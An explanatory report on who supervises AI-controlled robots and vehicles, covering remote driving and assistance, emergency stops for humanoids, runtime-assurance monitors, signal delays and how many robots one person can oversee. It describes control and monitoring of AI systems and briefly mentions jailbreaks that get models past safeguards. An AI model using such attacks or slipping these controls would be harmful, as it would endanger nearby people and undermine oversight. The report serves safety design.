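# Who supervises AI-controlled robots and human-machine systems

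## What does it mean to supervise a robot that an AI controls?

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine, such as a driverless car, a delivery drone or a humanoid robot. Most industrial robots repeat motions that a programmer set in advance. In a growing number of newer machines, a large neural network, the controlling model, turns camera images and instructions in ordinary language into motor commands. Supervising such a machine involves watching what it does, stepping in when it goes wrong and answering for the result. A forklift driver does all three, but with an AI-controlled robot the work can be split among people in different companies and countries, and nobody may be responsible for some of it.

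### A robot in a care home

Suppose a care home leases a humanoid robot. It carries trays and laundry, patrols the corridors at night and supports unsteady residents as they walk to the bathroom. A manufacturer in one country built the body, and a developer in another trained the model that controls it and updates that model over the internet. When the robot gets stuck, it sends a contractor a request for help, and the contractor's staff look through its cameras from a distant office and tell it how to continue.

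One night, a few hours after an update, the robot is walking a resident down the corridor while the nurse on duty is one floor up. It stops at a laundry trolley and requests help. An operator at the contractor sees the trolley and lets the robot go round it. The robot turns more sharply than it did the day before, and the resident, who is holding its arm, falls.

The accident is hypothetical, but most of the arrangement already exists. According to a company press release, APOC Wire's *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (2026), a start-up and a care-home operator have been testing a two-legged humanoid about 170 cm tall in a Japanese nursing home since July 2026. The robot, whose hardware comes from overseas, can patrol, and the companies plan to have it respond to nurse calls. The contractor has a real counterpart in Aktoria Robotics, a San Francisco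 start-up that offers companies remote human operators for tasks their robots cannot yet manage alone, according to International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026).

The arm is the part that is not yet common in care homes, where robots today mostly talk, entertain and carry things. HelloCare's *Australia's largest rollout of humanoid companion robots signals new era* (2026) describes 22 companion robots across one provider's homes, which have more than 1,500 residents. Global Times' *How large is China's companion robot market?* describes a wheeled humanoid that delivers supplies and folds clothes in a Shenzhen nursing home. In The Straits Times' *'You don't feel so alone'*, a report on an eldercare centre in Beijing, a representative of the centre's robot supplier says physical assistance is the area being developed most cautiously.

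### What there is to supervise

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, place embodied AI at the intersection of classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents, which have autonomy but no bodies. They concede that the term is partly marketing, used to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics. But the underlying technology has also changed. In a vision-language-action model, the kind that controls the Japanese humanoid, one network processes images, words and movement together and generates the next movement much as a chatbot generates the next word.

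The care home's robot is also a *mobile extension* of an AI, meaning a robot, vehicle or drone through which an AI acts, often while part of that AI runs elsewhere. The nurse can see the robot in the corridor but not the model, which may run partly in a distant data centre and may be moving hundreds of other machines at the same time. Stopping this robot stops one extension but doesn't change the model.

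In a *human-machine hybrid*, a person's intentions and a machine's decisions together produce one action. With a brain-controlled arm, for example, the wearer intends to pick up a cup and software works out the grip. The wearer is the most obvious supervisor, but is also part of the system that needs supervising. Methods of shared control, which combine the person's and the machine's commands into one movement, do not remove this difficulty.

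### Who might do it

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires that it always be possible to correct a machine to keep it safe. Perlo and colleagues point out that the requirement leaves open who should do the monitoring. It could be users, the government, or a private body delegated to do it, perhaps one that itself relies on AI. In the care home, there are seven candidates for this role.

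| Candidate | In the care home | What it can see and do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The firm abroad that trained the model | Knows the model from tests; can change or withdraw it; is not in the building |
| Manufacturer | The firm that built the body | Sets limits on speed and force and fits the stop button, mostly before delivery |
| Deployer | The care home, which puts the robot to use | Chooses its tasks, hours and rooms; has staff on site |
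| Remote operator | The contractor's staff | Sees through the cameras on request; advises, or in some services drives |
| User | The resident on its arm, or a nurse giving it an instruction | Is closest to the harm; may be too frail or too busy to act |
| Public authority | A safety regulator or care inspectorate | Can order changes or a withdrawal; usually arrives before or after the event |
| Another AI | Software that checks each movement against limits | Can react faster than any person; cannot bear blame or pay damages |

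Real deployments mix these roles. At the Beijing centre, according to The Straits Times, the local government provides money and oversight, a private operator runs the daily services, and a state-backed platform supplies machines from 24 robotics firms. One of those firms has a full-time therapist there to help visitors put on its exoskeleton suits.

### How they might do it

The most direct form of supervision is *remote driving*, also called teleoperation, in which a distant person steers, brakes or moves the machine. Hannover Messe's *Care staff control humanoid telerobots for the first time* (2025) reports a German project in which care staff used virtual-reality equipment to control a humanoid in private households, over 23 days in total. The American company 1X sells consumers a humanoid, NEO, that also relies on remote control. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, and can do only basic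 tasks alone. For anything harder, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the owner books a session and a 1X employee takes over from California, seeing and hearing through the robot. During the session there is little autonomy to supervise, because the employee is operating the robot.

In *remote assistance*, a distant person gives the machine advice or permission, but the machine controls its own movement. The robotaxi company Waymo works this way. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate hearing in February 2026 that its remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, "provide guidance. They do not remotely drive the vehicles." The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* adds that these agents supply context, such as road conditions or an unusual obstacle, and do not control steering,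 acceleration or braking. Remote assistance is easily confused with remote driving. Sims's *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines* first said that the cars switched control to remote drivers, and the site had to print a correction.

The difference also matters in the corridor, where the contractor's operator cleared the detour but the model determined how sharply the robot turned. Another weakness of assistance on request is that the request comes from the robot, so nobody is alerted if its software doesn't detect a problem.

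*Continuous monitoring* closes that gap by having a person watch throughout, ready to stop the machine. The person is then "on the loop". A therapist in Beijing who runs three or four massage robots at once is doing something close to this. But monitoring works only while the person pays attention. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles in a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Oversight then lapses even though the person is still present.

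The last form is *approval before action*, in which a person is "in the loop" and the machine may not proceed until that person agrees. It suits actions that are few and can wait. The care home could reasonably require a nurse's consent before the robot lifts anyone out of bed, but not before each step of a walk to the bathroom. The value of approval also depends on how much the approver knows. The operator in the example approved the detour based on a camera image that gave her no information about the update.

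These forms of supervision can be combined. A robot may work under monitoring for most of a shift, pause for an approval, ask for advice at a blocked door, and end the shift with a person driving it.

### Watching, intervening and paying

Watching a robot, being able to stop it and being liable for the damage it causes are separate roles, though people often speak of "the supervisor" as if one party held all three. On the night of the fall, the remote operator was watching. The nurse could have pressed the stop button if she had been there. The care home, the manufacturer or the developer might be liable, though none of their managers was watching.

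Peña's testimony shows how easily the positions can be confused. He told the senators that Waymo is always in charge of driving. That is a statement about control if "Waymo" means the software, but it sounds like a statement about responsibility if it means the company, which is the only one of the two that can pay compensation. Perlo and colleagues similarly object that rules holding a vehicle's keeper responsible for the harm it does overlook the complex relations between manufacturer, software updater, operator and owner.

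There can be good reasons to keep the positions apart. An insurer pays for accidents it could not have prevented, and an inspector is more useful if she does not work for the firm she inspects. Problems arise when the party who must pay cannot influence the party who can act, or when the person who watches has no power at all. According to Sterz and colleagues, a mere observer does not exercise effective oversight, and neither does someone with what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or the ability to report problems to a workplace that ignores the reports.

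### Four conditions

A party that is to count as a robot's supervisor must meet four conditions:

1. **Enough information.** It knows what the robot is doing, what the robot is likely to do next and what would follow from stepping in.
2. **The ability to act in time.** It has a working means of changing the robot's behaviour before the harm occurs, and is alert enough to use it.
3. **The authority to act.** It may use that means without waiting for a permission that would come too late.
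4. **Answerability for the result.** It must afterwards explain what it did or failed to do, and bear consequences.

The list draws heavily on Sterz and colleagues but is not identical to theirs. They hold that a person's oversight is effective if and only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (sufficient knowledge of the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. On their account, the first three make a person morally responsible, so effective oversight is moral responsibility plus the right intentions. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and oversight that is enough for a robot that folds laundry may not be enough for one that lifts people.

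This report splits causal power into two conditions, being able to intervene in time and having the authority to do so, because a person supervising a moving machine can meet one without the other. A junior carer may be within reach of the stop button but believe she is not allowed to press it, while a director with the authority to stop the robot may be asleep at home. Ono, who runs a company in Japan, likewise argues in *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* that frontline workers need clear authority to override a machine, usable controls, and a way to escalate problems without being punished for acting.

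The other change replaces Sterz and colleagues' condition about intentions with answerability. An outsider cannot easily inspect a supervisor's intentions, but a contract or statute can specify who has to explain an accident. Answerability is an imperfect substitute. Sterz and colleagues note that people who feel accountable may pay closer attention, but also that people who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. A supervisor who has learned to avoid overrides can therefore still formally meet the fourth condition. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on Sterz and colleagues' conditions, suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

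In the corridor case, nobody met all four conditions. The nurse had the authority to stop the robot and would have to account for the fall, but she was upstairs and nobody had told her about the update. The operator could see the trolley and had authority to advise. Whether she could have halted the turn once it began depends on her controls and the signal delay, and she answers to the contractor, not to the resident. The developer was best placed to know that the update changed how the robot turns and could have withheld it, but by the evening it could do nothing. The three together don't amount to one competent supervisor unless somebody connects them, for instance by requiring the developer to tell the home what an update changes before the robot next takes a resident's arm.

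### What a body changes

Much of this would also apply to a chatbot. Perlo and colleagues argue that making the underlying model safe is not enough to make a robot safe, because a safe model can still be put in an unsuitable body or a badly run workplace. They accept much of the objection that the robot adds little to the problem, since robots that run on language models inherit their weaknesses, including jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards.

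They sort the risks of embodied AI into four groups:

- physical, from deliberate attacks to accidents;
- informational, such as surveillance and false statements;
- economic, including lost jobs and concentrated wealth;
- social, among them bias, unclear accountability and unhealthy attachment to machines.

A supervisor of the kind discussed so far can help with the first group and parts of the second and fourth. A nurse with a stop button can't do anything about unemployment, which is a matter for governments. A well-supervised robot may even displace workers faster than a badly supervised one.

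In the physical group, harm can be immediate and irreversible. Ono contrasts a flawed recommendation, which a firm can undo, with a robot that drops a part or loses its balance on a factory floor. He overstates the contrast a little, since nobody can undo a leak of medical records either. But people often have hours to notice a software error, compared with perhaps a second for a fall. Testing beforehand helps less than one would hope, because models trained in simulation often behave differently in real rooms, which roboticists call the reality gap. Ono also warns that changing the model can alter a machine's paths and safety margins, which is what went wrong in the corridor.

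People put at risk by a robot may never have agreed to its use. Someone who opens a chatbot chooses to use it, but a visitor who meets the robot on the stairs has made no such choice, nor has a resident whose open door it passes with its cameras on and an operator watching. Perlo and colleagues observe that a mobile robot can collect far more data than a fixed camera, and that its recordings can be used in later training without the informed consent of the people it observed. 1X lets customers opt out of some data collection, according to BGR, but their guests don't make that choice.

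A car mostly stays on roads, so a regulator can test it for a limited environment. A humanoid robot can go from a corridor to a bedroom to the street, encountering people with different rights and coming under different authorities. The people supervising it may also be in another country. Senator Edward Markey objected to Waymo's use of overseas staff, arguing that their information could arrive late, that they might not know American roads, and that the link was vulnerable to attack. Waymo requires these workers to hold driving licences and checks their driving histories, which partly addresses the second concern but does little about the others.

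Finally, switching the machine off can itself be dangerous. A closed program is normally harmless, but a car that stops dead in a motorway lane is a hazard, and a drone that loses power falls. Two-legged robots have to keep their balance. The Los Angeles Times' *Robot caregiver helps aging Americans stay in their homes* (2026), about a wheeled care robot called Stretch, notes that a humanoid that trips and falls endangers people with limited mobility. In the corridor, cutting the power might have brought the robot down on top of the resident. She needed a supervisor to order it to stand still with its motors running.

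## How can a moving robot be stopped or overruled?

An order to stand still only helps if it reaches software that can carry it out in time. Newer AI-controlled robots tend to run several layers of software at different speeds. A person can intervene at each layer, but a command given to the top layer takes longer to reach the motors, and the software may misinterpret it on the way.

### From an instruction to a movement

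Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers of control in the American company's humanoid robot. The top layer, System 2, interprets the scene and any spoken request and sets a goal, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. System 1 combines that goal with camera images and touch to produce target positions for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 keeps the robot balanced and handles its contact with objects, 1,000 times a second. This is the company's own account, and The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that Figure published no error rates for its demonstration and didn't say how many attempts it took. The layering makes sense because a model large enough to understand spoken requests is generally too slow to keep a robot balanced.

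Spoken commands go to the large model first. In the previous version, according to Figure's *Helix*, this model ran only seven to nine times a second and kept updating a compressed version of the goal, which the faster layer read. If someone shouts "stop", such a robot continues with the old goal until the large model has processed the words. One cycle takes 110 to 140 milliseconds (ms), during which the faster layer sends more than 20 further sets of joint targets. That is still quick by human standards. The bigger worry is that the large model misunderstands the command, so that the robot puts down the cup it is holding and keeps walking.

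| Layer | How a person can intervene | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Large model that sets goals | Spoken or typed instruction; approval or refusal of a plan | After at least one cycle, over 100 ms in Helix, if the model interprets it correctly |
| Policy that turns goals into movements | Remote driving; a lower speed limit | Within a few cycles of 5 ms, plus the delay on the link |
| Controllers for balance and force | Stop button or safety sensor; force limits set beforehand | Within milliseconds, though the body needs longer to come to rest |

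In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando, of Panasonic, argues that authority over stopping should increase towards the bottom of this table. Ando divides the system into a distant cloud, a computer on the site and the robot itself. The cloud may propose plans but should have no direct authority to stop the robot. The site computer approves, changes or rejects the proposals, and the robot's own controllers have final authority over movement. Each proposal would also expire, for instance after 500 ms, so that the robot never acts on outdated information about the room. Ando offers this as a design and reports no tests of it. In the care home, the nurse's stop button would work even while a model in a data centre was still sending instructions to walk.

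### The emergency stop

The stop button on a factory machine traditionally cuts the power, which machinery standards call Stop Category 0. In Category 1 the machine brakes under power before losing power, and in Category 2 it brakes and stays powered. Losing power is normally harmless for an arm bolted to the floor.

Safety standards assume that a machine without power is safe, but a two-legged robot falls over when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap". Aaron Prather, who chaired an expert group on humanoids at the engineering association IEEE, says in t3n's *Warum humanoide Roboter ihre eigenen Sicherheitsregeln brauchen* that the fall can be more dangerous than letting the robot continue. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg), and Michele Silva, a safety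 engineer, said in an article carried by Mint that one of them "can fall over and crush you". Manufacturers said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by a humanoid. That is only mildly reassuring, since few humanoids work close to people yet and some of those in factories work inside a cage.

Bystanders may be unable to find a robot's controls. *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, by Jacobs, describes a video from a restaurant in the San Francisco Bay Area in which a dancing humanoid scatters tableware while staff try to hold it. One of them appears to be searching for the controls in a phone app. The company denied a malfunction and said the robot had been closer to diners than usual.

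Ding and colleagues at Siemens measured how long a proper stop takes for a Unitree G1 humanoid moving small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 m space. A light curtain guarded the open side. When a person or object breaks one of its light beams, a safety controller wirelessly orders the robot to stand still with its motors running. Detection takes 11 ms, the controller's input and processing up to 50 ms, the wireless message usually 30 to 39 ms and its reception up to 20 ms. The body then takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to come to rest. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, though it would be nearer 1.3 if the wireless message took its full allowance of 192 ms.

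The relevant standard assumes that a person walks at 1.6 m per second, which means they cover about 1.8 m in 1.1 seconds. That is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them. Braking harder doesn't necessarily help, because an abrupt halt can tip the robot over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to put that foot down before it can stop.

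The longer-term obstacle is proving safety. In Siemens's reference design for ordinary machines, two switches cut the power, and they are estimated to fail dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. Ding and colleagues have no such figure for the software that keeps the humanoid on its feet, so they don't claim safety certification for the whole cell. A standards panel examining the loss of stability expects to publish by mid-2028, according to Mint.

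### Collapsing, kneeling or standing still

Manufacturers have come up with several alternatives to simply cutting the power. Neura Robotics, a German company, told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. In t3n, Agility Robotics describes a *safe posture* for its robot Digit, which might put down its load and go onto its hands and knees before switching off. Other companies avoid the balance problem by putting the robot on a heavy wheeled base.

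A robot needs time and working joints to kneel, so one with a failed knee may only be able to collapse. A collapse that is acceptable in an empty warehouse aisle could injure a care home resident holding the robot's arm. A humanoid in a care home therefore probably needs more than one way to stop, and a way to choose between them.

Engineers use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a machine should reach when it cannot continue safely. For a car, this might mean parking at the roadside. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to legged machines. Its emergency stop starts a fallback controller that brings the robot into a stable posture. The fallback works only from certain positions and speeds, so the robot has to stay within that range throughout its normal work. A running humanoid may look fine but already be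 unable to stop without falling, however quickly someone presses the button.

### When the connection drops

A stop order can't arrive over a broken link, so the robot's own software has to detect the break. The usual device is a watchdog, a timer that restarts whenever a valid message arrives and stops the robot if it runs out. Ding and colleagues interrupted communication with a humanoid robot in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point or disconnecting an antenna, and tested each three times. In all 12 trials the robot reached a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is a good result for a small enclosed cell, where standing still is sensible.

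Stopping may not be safe on a road. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis halted in the Chinese city of Wuhan, according to police quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were stranded in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and were afraid to get out. Police reported no injuries. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, reports several rear-end collisions and says one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

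The same article says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimal risk" routine that stopped them where they were. Baidu hasn't confirmed this. The company had published no detailed cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), although users had been able to book cars again in some outer districts since August. If the explanation is right, the routine worked as intended but still left people in danger because it didn't account for where the cars were.

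A link can also become useless without failing completely. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 knocked out traffic signals and mobile networks. Stalled Waymo cars blocked streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the power cut, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the late replies added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Some robotaxis also blocked others. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points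 out that staff might need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

What a robot should do without a connection therefore depends on where it is and what it is doing. Several driverless-car companies say their vehicles typically pull over, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which draws on the companies' answers to questions he sent in February 2026. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft mandatory standard in China would require vehicles to cope with a poor connection or failed remote help using their own systems. The care home's robot needs similar local rules. It should stand still if a resident is holding its arm, but if it is blocking a fire door, it should move out of the way before stopping.

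### Checking a movement before the robot makes it

A stop button depends on somebody pressing it. *Runtime assurance* is a way of overruling the controlling model automatically, by letting a simple, checked controller override it when it is about to leave safe limits. It works like this:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a turn at a certain speed.
2. A checker predicts where the action would lead and compares the result with limits on, for example, distance to people, force and tilt.
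3. If the prediction stays within the limits, the robot carries out the action.
4. If it doesn't, the simple controller takes over and slows, stops or retreats.
5. The check repeats many times a second, and the model regains control once its proposals are within the limits again.

The checker doesn't need information about why the model proposed an action. In the corridor, a limit on turning speed while someone holds the robot's arm would have slowed the turn, even though nobody had told the nurse about the update.

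*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar scheme to the emergency stop itself. When the stop command comes, the software must choose between halting upright and going down with the joints damped. One neural network estimates the probability that an upright stop will succeed, and another produces a danger score from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stay upright only if both results are favourable in each of the last few readings.

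In simulation, the stopping controller succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting positions taken from recordings of human movement. Its success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m per second, and the robot could recover at speeds up to about 2 to 3 m per second. The checker was right about 99.78% of the stops it approved, and it wrongly approved 3.89% of those that would fail. If both figures refer to the same trials, they imply that it also rejected roughly a third of the stops that would have worked. In those cases the robot would go to the floor unnecessarily. That may be acceptable in a warehouse as a way to avoid bad approvals, but it is a serious drawback beside a frail person.

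The trials on a physical robot covered only five recorded movements. Although the damped fall is simple, the two estimators and the stopping controller were built with machine learning, which weakens the usual case for runtime assurance. Ding and colleagues say that a similar monitor can reduce the risk but cannot by itself provide the evidence that certification requires.

### Safe movements, bad ideas

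Engineers can set limits on distance and force because both can be measured, but a useful force limit depends on which part of the body a robot's arm might hit. Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics says in t3n that a blow to the throat with a fraction of the force the company's Digit robot uses to carry a 22 kg load could seriously injure a person.

It is much harder to formalise whether an instruction is a bad idea. Suppose a confused resident asks the robot at two in the morning to take her out to the garden. The robot walks slowly, holds her gently and avoids every obstacle, and she ends up outside in the cold. To refuse, the software would have to take account of who is asking, what she is allowed to do, the weather and the rules of the home. Ando concedes that existing robot standards do not solve such problems. Under his scheme, each proposal would state its purpose and whether a person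 must approve it. A reviewer could examine that information, but it wouldn't enable the software to judge whether the purpose is sensible. Another AI model might judge that, but somebody would then have to supervise that model too.

Adding more rules helps only up to a point. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises an industry panel that considered it impossible to list every situation in advance. The panel also noted that following a rule can be less safe than breaking it, as when a car has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard.

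All seven companies that Senator Markey questioned said that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. But his office's report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. One incident isn't enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a vehicle's own checks can miss a mistake that most drivers would recognise.

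### How far a vehicle travels before a command arrives

A person might have recognised the mistake, but a remote person sees everything late. The distance a vehicle travels before a remote command reaches it is its speed multiplied by the total delay:

distance = speed × (delay to the person + reaction time + delay back)

At 40 km/h a vehicle covers 11.1 m per second. With a network delay of 250 ms each way and 1.5 seconds for the person to react, it travels about 22 m before the command arrives, then about 12 m more while braking firmly at 5 m/s². Human reaction accounts for almost 17 of the first 22 m, so a faster network could save less than 6 m. The person will also take longer than 1.5 seconds to react if they aren't already watching. With these delays, a vehicle at this speed has to avoid collisions by itself.

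The companies reported these one-way delays to Markey's office. A dash means that its report gives no figure.

| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to US staff, 250 ms to staff abroad | – |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms back to it | – |
| Aurora | None provided | None provided |
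| Tesla | None provided | None provided |

These figures are hard to compare. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports medians, so half of its messages take longer, and a median doesn't show how much longer. May Mobility's worst case is more than three times its usual delay. The report criticises Waymo for the slower link to its staff overseas, but at 40 km/h the extra 100 ms each way adds only about 2 m of travel, and Waymo's remote staff don't drive the cars.

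Delay is a constant problem in remote driving because the driver steers by an image of where the vehicle was, and the vehicle has moved on by the time a correction arrives. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can be enough to make remote driving dangerous, and says nobody has established a comparable threshold for remote assistance. When a stationary vehicle is waiting for advice, a delay of a few hundred milliseconds hardly affects its passengers. But a pedestrian may step in front of the vehicle after the remote assistant has looked, so it must check its surroundings again before it moves. If the vehicle is waiting in a live traffic lane, the minutes it may spend in a queue for help matter far more than the delay in the link.

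Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a vehicle at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). At that speed, the vehicle still travels about 9 m during a 2-second delay. The delay therefore matters a great deal for Tesla, which is one of the two companies that gave no figure for it.

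## How many robots can one person supervise?

If every robot needed its own full-time operator, automating it would save little labour. Companies therefore try to have each person supervise many robots. Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can supervise effectively the *fan-out*.

The usual estimate starts from two quantities. The neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can work acceptably by itself, and the interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to sort out each problem. Once a supervisor has dealt with one robot, she has NT free before it needs her again. She can help NT/IT other robots in that time, so counting the first one:

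fan-out = NT / IT + 1

Suppose a laundry robot in the care home runs for nine minutes between problems, and each problem takes a minute to fix. The fan-out is ten. But a supervisor with ten such robots is busy every minute of her shift, and she keeps up only if no two robots need fixing at once. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how many robots she can supervise.

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated the limit for drones inspecting buildings in a simulation. They divided the average interval between the interventions a drone needs by the average length of an intervention. This gives the number of drones one person can supervise, called the fan-out, if the interval runs from the start of one intervention to the start of the next. Each drone needed a person about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds on average, so the fan-out was 10.6. The 25-second average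 includes relaunching a recharged drone, which took about 5 seconds, flying one out of trouble by hand, which took 38, and replanning a route, which took 51.

The formula omits the time a supervisor spends switching between robots and regaining an understanding of each scene, and the time robots spend waiting in a queue. Researchers can add the first two to IT if they measure them, and Xu and colleagues allowed 5 seconds for a pilot to take in the situation. Waiting time is harder to include because it depends on what all the other robots are doing.

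### Ten robots and a supervisor with time to spare

Qiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse to Advance*, estimated how busy one person would be with several robot arms that practise a task, such as fitting a disk over a rod, and then undo it so that they can try again. A person steps in only when the undoing fails. For N robots, the average share of the person's time that this takes is:

load = N × intervention time / autonomous time

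Qiao and colleagues measured how much help a single robot needed on each of four tasks and extrapolated to ten robots, but never ran ten together. On the disk task, one robot needed 21 seconds of help during 2,472 seconds of autonomous work, so ten robots would occupy a person 8.5% of the time. On a task with test tubes, one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365, so ten would occupy a person 30.8% of the time. The ten-robot estimates for the other two tasks were 22.3% and 23.6%.

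Switching between robots could greatly change the result. The disk robot failed to reset itself in about a fifth of its cycles, or roughly 12 times if that rate held over the run's 60 practice episodes. The 21 seconds of help would then average less than 2 seconds per failure, which is plausible only for someone already standing at the table. If a person with ten robots needed another 15 seconds each time to notice the problem, walk over and look, the load would rise from 8.5% to about 81%.

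### What people notice when they watch a fleet

A supervisor who watches continuously has to keep track of robots that don't currently need her, and neither formula includes that work. Attention can lapse even with one machine. Xu and colleagues tested larger fleets with six experienced drone pilots, who wore a headset that showed a miniature 3D model of five buildings and the drones around them. The pilots supervised fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes each, in varying order. Three times per session, the experimenter paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as which drones had stopped and why.

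| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of individual drones (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload, as rated by the pilots (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Most of the drop in pilots' awareness came between 5 and 10 drones, below the calculated fan-out of 10.6. Xu and colleagues therefore treat 10.6 as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range. With 15 drones, pilots mostly stopped improving routes and reacted to alerts instead. One licensed pilot called 5 drones comfortable but said they handle 15 only in a simulator.

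Total output kept rising, however. A company that measured only the number of points inspected would choose 15 drones, although its pilots would know less about which drones were in trouble. The fall in output per drone may also exaggerate the disadvantage of a big fleet, because there were only 532 points to inspect and 15 drones covered about 90% of them. The study can't establish a precise limit, because it had six pilots and their scores varied widely. Real drones would also add signal delays and worse camera images.

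People also don't divide their attention evenly. In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) tracked the eyes of 12 novices who each watched eight minutes of recorded video from two wheeled robots working side by side. Participants looked over at a robot doing something precise with its gripper more often than the time it spent on such actions would predict, and at a robot driving or standing idle less often. One participant reported getting bored when a robot became stuck.

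This pattern is worrying because a stuck robot may need help and a moving one may run into somebody. But the evidence is thin, since the participants couldn't intervene, had to talk aloud while watching, and each saw a different pair of videos. People who watched the same type of scene agreed more closely than the whole group on which actions drew their eyes, so a screen layout that works for a kitchen may not suit a corridor. Until there are studies of working operators, it seems safer to have software raise an alert when a robot stops making progress than to rely on somebody noticing.

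### Waiting for the robot to ask

Companies can assign each person many more robots if nobody has to watch them. In February 2026, Waymo reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each. That is four times the drone pilots' theoretical limit, but Waymo's assistants only answer requests and don't monitor any vehicle continuously. The 70 include a specialised US team that deals with collisions and the emergency services, so fewer are free for ordinary questions. Some of the 3,000 cars will also be parked at any given moment, which reduces the number of active cars per assistant.

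Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo gives over 400,000 rides a week, so each ride gets less than two minutes of staff time on average, including the time assistants spend waiting for requests. The cars must therefore handle nearly all of their driving without advice.

A research project in Shanghai used far more supervisors per robot. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people supervised twelve robots that were learning manual tasks. The floor operator walked among the robots, watched for failures, called for takeovers and put objects back in place. The teleoperator stayed at a remote-control station and took over robots that needed a skilled demonstration. Software also predicted when a robot needed a takeover and when it had finished its task.

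Zhai and colleagues had one person watch twelve robots while another drove robots by remote control, so the average of six robots per person describes neither job well. They split the work this way so that the expensively trained teleoperator wouldn't lose time walking around and resetting scenes. The robots ended up succeeding in 80% to 95% of attempts at four tasks. This is evidence that the arrangement works for training, where a robot can usually wait for help without endangering anyone, but a robot supporting a resident with its arm can't wait as safely.

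### When several robots need help at once

How long a robot waits for help depends on how requests bunch together. Suppose each of ten robots needs help 3% of the time, independently of the others. Their supervisor then has an average load of 30%, close to the figure for the test tubes. The chance that no robot needs help at a given moment is 0.97¹⁰, or 73.7%, and the chance that exactly one does is 22.8%. Two or more therefore need help at once about 3.5% of the time, or about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their averages don't limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. They suggest staggering the robots' work but haven't tested it.

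Waits grow quickly as the spare time disappears. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, interventions vary widely in length, and one person handles them all:

average wait = IT × load / (1 − load)

If an intervention takes a minute on average, a robot waits an average of one minute for the supervisor at 50% load, four at 80% and nine at 90%. Waits are somewhat shorter in small fleets, because a robot that is already waiting makes no new requests. But a deployer still shouldn't assign a supervisor as many robots as the calculated fan-out, because the load would then be 100% and the queue in this model would grow without limit.

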